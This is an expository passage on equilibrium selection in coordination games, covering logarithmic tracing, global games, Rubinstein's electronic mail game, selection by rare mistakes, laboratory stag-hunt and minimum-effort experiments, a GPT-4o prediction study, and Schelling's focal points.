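Much of the later work uses tracing to compute equilibria and leaves aside the rest of Harsanyi and Selten's theory. Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues (2023) extended the logarithmic version to stochastic games, in which the players' choices affect which game they play next. Their method reaches an equilibrium in every finite stochastic game with discounted future payoffs, whereas the earlier linear method was guaranteed to work only in typical cases. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2025) adapts both versions to games with successive moves and any number of players. It represents strategies by sequences of moves, which avoids listing every complete plan for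 the game.

Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, found a simple formula for a related procedure. They consider games in which players get positive payoffs if they all choose the same option and nothing otherwise. Each player maximizes

λ × (expected payoff) + (sum of the logarithms of the player's probabilities).

At λ = 0, everyone chooses each option with equal probability. As λ grows, the payoffs become more important and the path approaches an equilibrium. With two players, who get a₁ and a₂ if they both choose a given option, the path leads to the option with the largest value of

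√a₁ + √a₂,

provided there is no tie. Zhang and Josef Hofbauer had proved this for two options in 2016, and Dong and Zhang extended it to any number.

The square of this expression is a₁ + a₂ + 2√(a₁a₂), so the rule combines the players' total payoff with the product that determines risk dominance in these games. It can therefore select an equilibrium that is not risk-dominant. Suppose option A pays the two players 9 and 1, while option B pays them 4 and 3. The square roots add up to 4 for A and about 3.73 for B, so Dong and Zhang's procedure selects A. The products are 9 for A and 12 for B, so B is risk-dominant. Harsanyi's linear procedure also selects B when it starts from the same guess that both options are equally likely, because the first player switches to B at t = 5/13, before the second would switch to A at t = 1/2.

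The square-root rule does not always hold with three players. In Dong and Zhang's counterexample, A pays the players 16, 1 and 1, while B pays each of them 4.41. The square roots add up to 6 for A and 6.3 for B, but the procedure selects A. The general rule is to find the maximum of

x / [(1 + a₁x)(1 + a₂x)(1 + a₃x)]

over all positive x for each option, then select the option with the smallest maximum. As λ grows from zero, this option is the first to reach its maximum, after which its probability approaches 1 and the others fade away. The maximum is about 0.0334 for A and 0.0336 for B. The difference is tiny, but it leads to an equilibrium in which two of the three players get less than a quarter of what B would have paid them.

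The formula does not apply to the stag hunt, where a hunter who chases rabbits alone still gets 8. It applies to the battle of the sexes, but the sum is √2 + √1 for both events, so Dong and Zhang's theorem selects neither.

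## How small doubts and rare mistakes pick an equilibrium

Harsanyi and Selten specify how players form their first guesses about each other and how they revise them. Other theorists instead change the game a little. In one approach, the players are slightly unsure of the payoffs. In another, a large population plays the game repeatedly and its members occasionally make mistakes. In two-by-two games, both approaches usually lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium, the less risky one for a player who is unsure what the other will do.

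### Slightly uncertain payoffs

In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a small error. Van Damme and Carlsson introduced the idea, and van Damme illustrates it with a stag hunt in which the value of hunting rabbits, x, can vary.

| | Stag | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, x + 1 |
| Rabbits | x + 1, 0 | x, x |

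If x is below 0, hunting stag is dominant, meaning it is better whatever the partner does. If x is above 3, hunting rabbits is dominant. Between 0 and 3, there are two strict equilibria, one in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt rabbits.

Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 4. Each hunter separately estimates x, with an error equally likely to be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. A hunter who expects the partner to hunt stag with probability p gets an average of 4p from hunting stag and x + p from hunting rabbits. Stag is therefore better only if 3p exceeds the hunter's estimate of x.

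A hunter whose estimate is above 3 hunts rabbits, because 3p can never exceed 3. A hunter whose estimate is exactly 3 does the same. The partner's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, and a partner with a higher estimate will hunt rabbits, so p is at most 1/2 and 3p is at most 1.5, far below 3. Hunting rabbits is also better at slightly lower estimates, where the partner is still fairly likely to have an estimate above 3. With errors of up to 0.1, this first step rules out hunting stag at every estimate above about 2.86.

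Each hunter can work this out about the other. A hunter whose estimate is just below 2.86 must now consider that the partner's may be above 2.86 and that the partner would then hunt rabbits. This second step lowers the boundary to about 2.74. The boundary keeps falling as long as a hunter whose estimate is exactly at the boundary strictly prefers rabbits. That hunter believes the partner will hunt stag with probability at most 1/2, so the boundary stops falling where 3 × 1/2 = x, at x = 1.5.

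The same argument works upward from 0. A hunter whose estimate is exactly 0 expects the partner to hunt stag with probability at least 1/2, so hunting stag is better. Repeating the argument raises the boundary below which hunters choose stag until it also reaches 1.5. Hunters therefore hunt stag at every estimate below 1.5 and rabbits at every estimate above it. Risk dominance also switches from the stag equilibrium to the rabbit equilibrium at 1.5, because the deviation losses, 3 − x at the stag equilibrium and x at the rabbit equilibrium, are equal there.

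Smaller errors make the steps shorter and more numerous, but the end point stays the same. If a shared stag paid 9 instead of 4, the boundary would be at x = 4. The stag hunt in our running example has x = 7, which is above this boundary, so slightly uncertain hunters would choose rabbits.

Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in two-by-two games the result hardly depends on how likely the different payoffs are or how the errors are distributed, provided the players think that either option could be dominant. These cases can be very remote. Suppose the errors are at most 0.01 and a hunter's estimate is 2. The hunter knows that x is at most 2.01, knows that the partner knows it is at most 2.03, and so on, with 0.02 more at each level. A value above 3 becomes possible only at the 51st level. If it were common knowledge that x was close to 2, both hunting stag would be an equilibrium, but with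 only fifty levels of knowledge the hunter chases rabbits.

Few people could follow such an argument, but Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, point out that they don't have to. A player who treats the partner as equally likely to choose either action, and picks the better reply, will make the same choice. The theory also assumes that the players have common knowledge of how the errors arise, even though they lack common knowledge of the payoffs. Morris and Shin concede that this assumption is hard to defend literally, but they value global games as a manageable way to represent people's uncertainty about each other's beliefs.

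The result also depends on the players' information coming from outside the game. But players often learn from each other's behavior, as traders do from prices. Angeletos and Pavan (2013) note in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria* that such games often have several equilibria again, although some predictions hold in all of them.

### Where the theories part with more players

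With two players, global games and Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance always select the same equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, showed that they can select different ones with more players. In the n-player hunt from the previous section, joining pays 1 only if everyone joins, and not joining pays a safe x. Joining is risk dominant if (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ is greater than x, but in the global game players join only if x is below 1/n.

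The limit of 1/n comes from the player whose estimate of x is exactly on the boundary. Players with lower estimates join, and those with higher estimates do not. The player on the boundary cannot tell whether their estimate is the lowest, the highest or somewhere in between, so the number of others who join is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. The hunt succeeds in only one of these n cases.

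With three players and a safe payoff of 0.35, the two approaches give different answers. Harsanyi and Selten's formula gives 0.65² = 0.4225, which is more than 0.35, so joining is risk-dominant. In the global game, the probability that both of the others join is 1/3 at the boundary, which is less than 0.35, so everyone takes the safe payoff.

Van Damme and Carlsson also compared a rule that Werner Güth proposed in 1990 and one from Güth and Kalkofen's 1989 theory. Each of the four rules amounts to a different assumption about the other players. Joining is the right choice if x is below the limit shown.

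| Rule | Assumption about the others | Limit with 3 players | Limit with 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Güth | All join or none does, with equal probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | Each joins independently with probability 1 − x | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Global game | Every number of joiners is equally likely | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Güth and Kalkofen | Each joins independently with probability 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

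Güth's limit doesn't depend on the size of the group, which is hard to accept for a hunt that one absence can ruin. Choosing among the other three is harder. Van Damme and Carlsson argue that the global game has a better foundation because what each player assumes about the others follows from a fully described game, while the other rules rest on stipulations about how players think.

A different calculation supports the global-game limit without any uncertainty about payoffs. This hunt has a potential, a single number for each outcome that changes by as much as the payoff of any player who switches alone. It is 0 if nobody joins, −kx if k players join but not all, and 1 − nx if everyone does. Everyone joining has the highest potential exactly when x is below 1/n. With three players and x = 0.35, the potential is −0.05 if all join, slightly below the 0 of the safe equilibrium, where nobody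 joins.

If smaller hunting parties sometimes succeed, the global-game limit is the average of what a hunter gets in parties of every size from 1 to n. For example, if a hunter gets 0 alone, 0.6 in a pair and 1 in a group of three, the limit is about 0.53.

In a similar three-player game, Morris and Shin gave two players much more accurate information than the third, and the boundary did not move. In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner studied games with more options, in which a higher choice by one player makes higher choices more attractive to the others. They proved that very small errors still leave a single outcome, but which one may depend on fine details of how the errors are distributed.

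All these results assume that the players' doubts have a common source. In Rousseau's story, by contrast, a hare may run past one hunter without the others seeing it. Van Damme and Carlsson also analyzed this case. Suppose each of ten hunters has an independent 1% chance of meeting a hare and leaving. The other nine all stay with probability 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. Everyone hunting stag unless they meet a hare is therefore an equilibrium as long as the safe payoff is at most 0.91, rather than the limit of 0.10 in the global game. Everyone always leaving is also an equilibrium, so independent doubts do not select either one. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the right kind of doubt depends on the situation. The hunters' doubts are related if they are all estimating how many hares live in the forest, but not if each might be tempted by a passing hare.

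### The electronic mail game

Uncertainty about what others know can prevent coordination even when the players exchange many messages. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) describes two players who face one of two coordination games, but only one player knows which. The version below is a simplified stag hunt, with names and probabilities from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

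A stag is in the forest with probability 0.49, and only Lizzi can see whether it is there. If the stag is there and both Lizzi and Joanna go out, each gets 2. A player who goes out loses 4 if the other stays home or there is no stag. A player who stays home always gets 0.

If Lizzi sees the stag, Lizzi's computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's. Joanna's computer confirms the message, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost, so the computers send 100 messages on average. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent and decides whether to go out. The messages are always true, so neither player has to wonder whether the other is lying.

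The two nevertheless never hunt the stag:

1. If there is no stag, Lizzi stays home.
2. If Joanna receives nothing, either there is no stag, which has probability 0.51, or the first message got lost, which has probability 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049. It is about 99% likely that there is no stag, so Joanna stays home.
3. Suppose Lizzi has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either the message got lost, with probability 0.01, or the confirmation did, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first is slightly more likely, at about 50.3%, and in that case Joanna stays home. Even if Joanna would go out in the other case, going out would give Lizzi about 2 × 0.497 − 4 × 0.503, or −1.02. Lizzi stays home.
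4. Suppose Joanna has confirmed the first message and heard nothing more. Either the confirmation got lost or Lizzi's reply did. The odds are the same as before, and if the confirmation got lost, Lizzi stays home by step 3. Joanna therefore stays home too.

The same argument applies to any number of messages. Whoever is waiting for a reply thinks it slightly more likely that their own last message got lost than that the reply did, and in that case the partner has one message fewer and stays home. Making the computers more reliable does not help, because the earlier loss is always the more likely explanation.

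If the stag's presence were common knowledge, both going out would be an equilibrium. After 100 messages, both players know that the stag is there, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels, but they still behave as if nobody had told Joanna anything.

The confirmations cause the trouble. If Lizzi's computer could send only one message and Joanna's could not reply, there would be an equilibrium in which Lizzi goes out when she sees the stag and Joanna goes out when she receives the message. Lizzi's expected payoff from going out would be 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94, and they would catch the stag 99% of the time it was there.

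### Approximate common belief

Lizzi can't be certain that the message arrived, so the version with one message never produces common knowledge, but it still works. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet identified the weaker condition that it satisfies, called common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does so, and so on. When the single message arrives, Joanna is certain of it and Lizzi is 99% sure, so its arrival is common 0.99-belief.

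Going out is worthwhile if the partner does so with probability above 2/3, so common 0.99-belief is more than enough. Monderer and Samet's condition requires somewhat less confidence than knowledge, but it requires that confidence at every level of belief about the other player's beliefs. The full electronic mail game does not meet this condition, because whoever sent the last message thinks it more likely than not that the partner never got it. The players can be nearly certain at many levels, but belief then drops below 1/2 at the next one.

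Morris and Shin explain that for every strict equilibrium there is some p below 1 such that players can play the equilibrium if the payoffs are common p-belief. In the running stag hunt, p has to be at least 7/8 for stag but only 1/8 for rabbits. In the kind of global game they analyze, it is never common p-belief, for any p above 1/2, that x lies on one side of a given value, because a hunter whose estimate is exactly at that value always thinks the partner's estimate is equally likely to be on either side. The stag equilibrium therefore lacks the level of common belief it needs, while the rabbit equilibrium needs much less.

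Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris used this connection to show that some equilibria survive all small doubts of this kind. For each player, there is a minimum probability they must assign to the others playing their part for playing their own to be a best response. If these probabilities add up to at most 1, then every game whose payoffs are almost certainly the original ones has an equilibrium in which the players almost always make the same choices as in the original equilibrium. In two-by-two games, the same total determines risk dominance, so the equilibrium in which both players hunt rabbits survives in the running stag hunt.

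Another reply to Rubinstein is that people don't reason through dozens of steps. Someone who stops after four steps has proved only that players with very few messages stay home. After ten messages, that person may well go out and expect the partner to do the same. But limited reasoning doesn't always lead players to go out. If Lizzi and Joanna follow Morris and Shin's rule of thumb, each treats the other as equally likely to go out or stay home. Each then expects 2 × 1/2 − 4 × 1/2 = −1 from going out, so both stay home.

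The most practical response is to announce the stag's presence to both players together, making it common knowledge. This also helps explain why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers repeat what everyone already knows. According to Morris and Shin, a trader learns from a public statement what other traders have heard, so a strong reaction can be rational. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that coordination can still fail when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. The failure also persists when the timing of messages is more realistic.

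### Rare mistakes in a population

The second way to select an equilibrium requires much less reasoning from the players. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a population whose members tend to adopt whatever is currently successful but occasionally try something else. Peyton Young obtained similar results the same year with players who have only partial information about past play.

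Suppose 100 people play our running example, the stag hunt. In each round, each person chooses stag or rabbit and plays that choice against all 99 others. From the second round on, each person chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous round, but has a small probability ε of choosing the other option by mistake. Without mistakes, a population in which everyone hunts stag would do so forever, as would one in which everyone hunts rabbits.

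Stag is the best reply if more than 7/8 of the other 99 people hunt it, which means at least 87. If everyone starts out hunting stag, 12 mistakes have no lasting effect, because each person who hunted stag still sees 87 others doing so. With 13 mistakes, the 87 remaining stag hunters each see only 86 others and switch to rabbits. The 13 who made mistakes see 87 stag hunters and switch back to stag, but they are too few, so they switch to rabbits in the following round.

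If everyone hunts rabbits, 88 hunters must switch to stag by mistake to upset the equilibrium. With 87, each of them would see only 86 others hunting stag and return to rabbits.

When ε is small, the chance of 13 mistakes in the same round is roughly proportional to ε¹³, and the chance of 88 to ε⁸⁸. The population therefore leaves the stag equilibrium far more easily than the rabbit equilibrium. As ε approaches zero, the proportion of time it spends hunting rabbits approaches 1. More generally, in a large population playing a symmetric two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, it takes more mistakes to upset the risk-dominant equilibrium than the other one.

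Rare mistakes can take an extremely long time to move a population to the risk-dominant equilibrium. If each of the 100 people makes a mistake 1% of the time, 13 or more will make one in the same round about once in 30 billion rounds. With one round a day, a population of stag hunters would keep hunting stag for more than 80 million years on average. Over any realistic period, the population's starting point matters more than risk dominance.

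The wait is much shorter in small groups. With eight people, a stag hunter needs all seven others to hunt stag, so a single mistake is enough to upset the equilibrium. At the same 1% error rate, the first mistake takes about 13 rounds on average. Selection by mistakes is therefore more plausible for small groups and for large populations in which people deal mainly with a few neighbors.

### Other mistakes and other beliefs

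These results assume that mistakes are equally likely in every situation. Bergin and Lipman (1996) question this in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. If mistakes are experiments, people already getting the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment, while people in a worse equilibrium may do so in the hope of escaping it.

In one stag hunt, both players get 8 from the better equilibrium and 6 from the safer one. If only one player tries for the better equilibrium, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. In a large population, about 40% of the players must make mistakes to move everyone away from the better equilibrium, compared with about 60% for the safer one, so the safer equilibrium is selected when mistake rates are equal.

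Suppose the mistake rate is ε when most people are near the safer equilibrium but only ε^a when most are near the better one. With N players, the chance of leaving the better equilibrium is roughly proportional to ε^(0.4aN), compared with ε^(0.6N) for the safer one. If a is greater than 1.5, the better equilibrium is harder to leave, and the population spends almost all its time there.

The ratio between the two rates has to grow as mistakes become rarer. Having stag hunters make half as many mistakes as rabbit hunters at every ε would not be enough, because a constant factor matters little compared with extra powers of ε. In the running stag hunt example, the exponent a would have to be about 7. If rabbit hunters made mistakes 1% of the time, stag hunters would have to make them about once in 100 trillion choices. The reversal is therefore much easier to believe in Bergin and Lipman's example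 than in the stag hunt.

Bergin and Lipman also proved that small mistake rates can be chosen to bring a population's long-run behavior as close as one likes to any long-run pattern that is possible without mistakes, such as everyone hunting stag forever. Rare mistakes therefore select an equilibrium only when combined with a theory of why people make them. Equal mistake rates are defensible if mistakes are pure noise, but harder to defend if they are experiments or errors in difficult calculations.

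Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, similarly object that selection by small doubts can depend on beliefs too remote for anyone to check. Suppose a hunter in the running stag hunt example is certain of the payoffs, certain that the partner is certain of them, and so on for 49 levels. The chain ends with an imagined hunter who enjoys stag hunting so much that they would do it even alone. Anyone certain of facing that hunter will hunt stag too, and the same reasoning applies at each level back to the real hunter, whose only rational choice is stag. If only the end of the chain changed, so that the imagined hunter loved rabbits instead, the real hunter's only rational choice would be rabbits.

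An option is rationalizable if common knowledge of rationality does not rule it out. Weinstein and Yildiz proved that a tiny change in beliefs can make any such option the only rationalizable one. The only predictions that hold under all such changes are those that could already be made without selecting an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, no prediction holds, because every option is rationalizable.

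This does not contradict Kajii and Morris, because they consider fewer kinds of doubt. Their players share one view of how likely each situation is, and in that view the original payoffs are almost certain. Weinstein and Yildiz allow individual players to hold unusual beliefs, however unlikely such players are.

Penta (2013) objects that their result drops every assumption of common knowledge about the payoffs, when keeping some is often justified. Two hunters may well take it for granted that nobody would wait for a stag alone when there are rabbits to catch. If that is common knowledge, no chain of beliefs can make stag the only rational choice, but one can still make rabbits the only rational choice.

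## How people choose when they cannot talk

Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory puts payoff dominance first, while theories based on small doubts and rare mistakes usually favor the less risky equilibrium. Experimenters have tested both ideas by paying people to play coordination games without communicating. Many players aim at first for the equilibrium with higher payoffs, even when it is riskier. Whether they keep doing so depends on the payoffs, the size of the group and what happens in the early rounds.

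### The minimum-effort game

One of the best-known experiments comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University played a stag hunt with seven options. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7. In dollars, a player who chose effort e earned

0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × e + 0.60.

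Everyone choosing the same effort level is a strict equilibrium, whichever level it is. Raising effort alone costs a player $0.10 per step and leaves the minimum unchanged, while lowering it alone saves $0.10 per step but loses $0.20 because the minimum falls. Everyone earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 gets only $0.10, whereas choosing 1 guarantees $0.70.

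Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, reports that players' effort choices varied widely at first and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72% of the players had reached effort 1, the opposite extreme from the effort of 7 that payoff dominance selects.

The experimenters then made effort free for five rounds, so that 7 could never pay less than another choice. This time 84% chose 7 immediately, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. When the cost of effort returned, 84% of the players dropped to effort 1 within five rounds. They had just seen nearly everyone choose 7 when it was free, but from that they could infer little about what the others would do when it was risky.

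### Group size and history

Group size matters because a single low choice hurts everyone. Suppose a player is choosing between 7 and 1 and thinks that each of the others will independently choose 7 with probability q and 1 otherwise. With n players, choosing 7 pays more on average if

qⁿ⁻¹ > 1/2.

The player needs to be only 50% sure of the partner in a pair, but about 95% sure of each of the others in a group of 15.

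Like the n-player stag hunt, this game has a potential, and the two potentials lead to similar predictions. When all n players choose effort e, the potential equals (0.20 − 0.10n)e, apart from a constant. With two players, the potential is the same at every common effort, but with more than two it is highest at effort 1. Payoff dominance, by contrast, selects the same effort for every group size.

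Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil also had some players play in pairs. Most pairs that stayed together reached effort 7. When partners changed every round, efforts showed no clear trend. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so small group size cannot fully explain the fixed pairs' success.

A player with a fixed partner can gain by setting an example. If the partner chooses 4, choosing 7 instead of 4 costs the player $0.30 in that round. If the partner then moves up to 7, both earn $0.30 more in every later round. In a large group, one player's example achieves nothing unless everyone follows it, and a player with a new partner each round does not benefit when an earlier partner moves up.

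Some people try to lead anyway. In *Leading to Efficient Coordination*, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2022) asked players in a repeated minimum-effort game to predict the lowest effort among the others. Many consistently chose a higher effort than they predicted, which loses money in the current round and makes sense mainly as an investment in later rounds.

The first round can also set a lasting precedent. In another experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, published in 1991, groups of nine earned more the higher their median effort was, and each player lost money for being far from it. The best equilibrium was again for everyone to choose 7. But groups quickly settled at the first round's median and stayed there, even when a better equilibrium was available. One careless or timid player cannot move the median of a group that has settled on a common effort, so the precedent was much more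 stable than in the minimum-effort game.

### Options that no one should choose

An option can affect which equilibrium people reach even if it is dominated, meaning that some other option always pays more. Ross, Cooper and colleagues (1987), in *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*, studied games with a dominated cooperative option as well as the equilibrium strategies. With practice, players reached a Nash equilibrium, though not always the best one. Changing the payoffs attached to the dominated option changed which equilibrium they reached.

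To see how this could happen, suppose each player in the running stag hunt can also choose to help the other, which always gives the helper a lower payoff than hunting rabbits. A hunter thinks there is a 10% chance that the partner will help. If a helper is equally useful to stag and rabbit hunters, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner hunts stag with probability above 0.79. If a helper is worth 35 to a stag hunter and 12 to a rabbit hunter, the threshold falls to 0.5. Both versions have the same equilibria, and no one helps in any of them.

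To explain their results, Ross and colleagues suggest that players start with some suspicion that the other player may be cooperative, then adjust as in Harsanyi's tracing procedure. Harsanyi and Selten's full theory excludes this suspicion because it deletes dominated options before the players form their first guesses.

### Same best replies, different behavior

In 2001, Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck compared three stag hunts in which hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner hunts stag too with probability above 0.8. Hunting rabbits is therefore risk-dominant in all three. For each game, 64 people played 75 rounds in groups of eight, with partners changing at random. The percentages below come from *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020), which combined the data with those of seven other experiments.

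| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's payoff if both hunt stag | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Payoff of a lone stag hunter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff of a lone rabbit hunter | 42 | 40 | 35 |
| Each player's payoff if both hunt rabbits | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| Players hunting stag in round 1 | 75% | 70% | 53% |
| Players hunting stag in round 8 | 71% | 55% | 31% |

The games differ in how much a player loses by choosing wrongly. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, the expected gain from choosing stag over rabbits is 15(p − 0.8) in the first game, 25(p − 0.8) in the second and 50(p − 0.8) in the third. When 60% of possible partners hunt stag, a stag hunter earns on average 3, 5 or 10 less than a rabbit hunter. Players gave up on stag faster in the games where this loss was larger. Between rounds 1 and 8, the share hunting stag fell by 4, 15 and 22 percentage points, respectively.

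The stag equilibrium also pays each player 33 more than the rabbit equilibrium in the first game but only 5 more in the third, so the size of the loss from a mistake does not explain everything. This difference probably accounts for some of the gap in round 1, before anyone had learned from a mistake. Whatever the reason, people behaved differently in games with the same best replies. This counts against best-reply invariance, the axiom of risk dominance that treats such games alike, as a description of behavior.

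### The stag hunter's basin of attraction

Risk dominance is a yes-or-no property. The size of stag's basin of attraction is a finer measure. It is the highest probability of the partner hunting rabbits at which hunting stag is still a best reply. In the running stag hunt example, it is 1/8. When both players face the same payoffs, stag is risk-dominant if its basin is larger than 1/2.

Dal Bó and colleagues' combined data cover 970 people who played without communication and changed partners between rounds. The size of the basin made little difference in round 1. By round 8, the share of players hunting stag was about 18 percentage points higher when the basin was ten points larger. In one of Clark, Kay and Sefton's games, which has a basin of 1/8, 52% of the 40 players hunted stag in round 1 and none did in round 8.

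Most of the earlier games had basins between 1/5 and 1/3, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a wider range. In each of 15 rounds, 70 students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once with the same partner, and they never met the same partner twice. Hunting stag together always paid 90 each and hunting rabbits together always paid 60. Only the payoffs for choosing differently varied. These are six of the 16 games:

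| Lone rabbit hunter gets | Lone stag hunter gets | Basin of stag | Hunting stag in round 1 | Hunting stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 0.09 | 40% | 9% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.38 | 47% | 20% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.57 | 63% | 57% |
| 25 | 40 | 0.76 | 84% | 97% |

By round 15, most players were choosing the risk-dominant option in 14 of the 16 games. The exceptions were the second game in the table, which was tied, and the fourth, where most players hunted rabbits although stag was risk-dominant. Basin size mattered much more above 1/2 than below it. Even so, separate groups could end up making very different choices in the same game. In the fifth game, more than 90% of one group came to hunt stag, compared with fewer than 20% of another.

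People could avoid stag because they dislike gambling, so Dal Bó and colleagues paid another 70 students in chances to win a fixed prize. Under this scheme, a player who wants the best chance of winning should maximize expected points, whatever their attitude to risk. The results were almost the same.

Playing 16 games at once discouraged players from hunting stag. When 68 other students played only the third game, the share hunting stag rose with experience to a high level, even though rabbits were risk-dominant. Adding three more options to this game did not change the pattern, so the larger number of choices is unlikely to explain the difference. The neighboring games on the screen may have influenced players. In round 1, they were more likely to hunt stag in a game if the games around it had larger basins.

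Researchers now also use the basin to measure differences between people. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026), each participant plays seven stag hunts without feedback. The paper's score for each participant weights each choice of stag by the size of stag's basin, so choosing stag counts most where it is least risky.

### First choices and expectations

First-round choices are the fairest test of the selection criteria, because the players have not yet learned anything about each other. The earlier experiments that Dal Bó and colleagues combined included 11 games, differing in more than the scale of their payoffs, in which hunting rabbits was risk-dominant. In eight of them, a majority still hunted stag in round 1. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2009), in *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, reach a similar conclusion about first choices in the games of van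 Huyck, Battalio and Beil. Among models in which players aim for a particular equilibrium but make mistakes, payoff dominance fitted the data better than risk dominance or maximin.

Payoff dominance is still a poor guide to what any one person will do. In the 16-game experiment, it matched the majority's first choice in only 11 games, while risk dominance did so in 13. In *To Catch a Stag*, Jagau (2024) separated the effects of the two criteria by varying players' incentives independently of how their choices affected each other. Players got no feedback and stated what they expected others to do. Each criterion affected choices independently of the other.

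Players' expectations about each other explained their reactions to risk dominance and most of their reactions to payoff dominance. Those who hunted stag for its higher payoff to both players mostly did so because they expected others to hunt it too. Jagau finds that caring about the partner and assuming that others think alike played only a minor role. Stated expectations are imperfect evidence, since people may report whatever justifies the choice they want to make. But if they are roughly accurate, a high shared payoff leads people to hunt stag mainly by making them expect that others will.

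People can also reject an equilibrium that is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Keser and Vogt, in *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, report a two-by-two game with such an equilibrium in which only half the players chose the corresponding strategy. They propose a modified form of risk dominance to explain this.

Passing both tests may not be enough for people to choose an equilibrium. In an invented example, two players get 100 each if both choose A and 49 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 50. A player who deviates alone loses 50 at A and 49 at B, so A passes both tests. But choosing A yields either 100 or nothing, while choosing B yields 49 or 50, so many people would prefer B. An ordinary dislike of risk may not explain this, however, because the lottery payments in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment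 did not change behavior.

Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, proposes that people compare how much the payoff of stag stands out with how much its risk does. This rule outperformed other criteria on data from ten experiments. It also allows for unobserved differences between individuals.

### A test on 1,500 games

Most of these experiments used a few games chosen to set one criterion against another. Manning and Horton, whose comparison of AI agents with Harsanyi and Selten's theory came up earlier, instead drew 1,500 games at random from a family of 883,320. In each game, two people choose whole numbers from a given range. They earn points for their own number and can earn a bonus that depends on both numbers. In some games both players can get the bonus, for example by choosing the same number. In others only one can, for example by choosing exactly one less than the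 opponent.

The final data came from 4,249 people in 1,490 games. Each person played one game once, so the test covers only first choices. Manning and Horton modified Harsanyi and Selten's procedure so that it selects only equilibria in which both players use the same strategy. They also spread 20% of each equilibrium's probability evenly over all the options, because people sometimes choose at random.

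AI agents based on the language model GPT-4o, instructed to reason a certain number of steps ahead, made the best predictions. Manning and Horton had fitted the mix of instructions to earlier human data from a related game. For each alternative, the table shows the probability these agents gave to people's actual choices divided by the probability the alternative gave to those choices, on average. A lower number means the alternative predicted better.

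| Alternative | Agents' advantage |
|---|---|
| Every option equally likely | 1.22 |
| Modified Harsanyi–Selten procedure | 1.38 |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 |
| GPT-4o without special instructions | 1.54 |
| One option picked at random | 4.21 |

The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that some people choose at random and that others choose the best response to those who reason less than they do. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure predicted slightly better than this model, but worse than treating every option as equally likely.

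The scoring partly explains this poor result, because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a game has ten options and the selected equilibrium uses only one. After the adjustment for random play, the procedure gives that option a probability of 82% and each of the others 2%, while the uniform guess gives every option 10%. The procedure scores better than the uniform guess only if more than about 43% of people choose the predicted option.

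The result also does not isolate the choice between equilibria. Of the 1,487 games for which the procedure returned an answer, 467 had only one equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, so there was nothing to select. Any error in those games comes from assuming that people play such an equilibrium the first time they see a game.

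## Focal points

Two people have to meet in New York on a given day, but they have not agreed on a time or place and cannot communicate. Any time and place will do as long as both choose the same ones, so the game has an enormous number of equilibria. When the American economist Thomas Schelling put this problem to a group of people, the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Many of them lived in New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from New Haven to New York arrive at Grand Central. In another problem, two people each name a positive whole number and win a prize if the numbers match. The most common answer was 1. When 42 people had to match a partner by calling heads or tails, 36 called heads, so two of them chosen at random would match 75% of the time.

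A focal point is an option that players expect each other to choose because it stands out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling reported that many people chose Grand Central when asked where they would try to meet someone in New York. Meeting there gives the players no higher payoff than meeting anywhere else, so a payoff table gives no reason to choose it. Schelling claimed that players often use names, places and shared history, which the table leaves out, to select an equilibrium.

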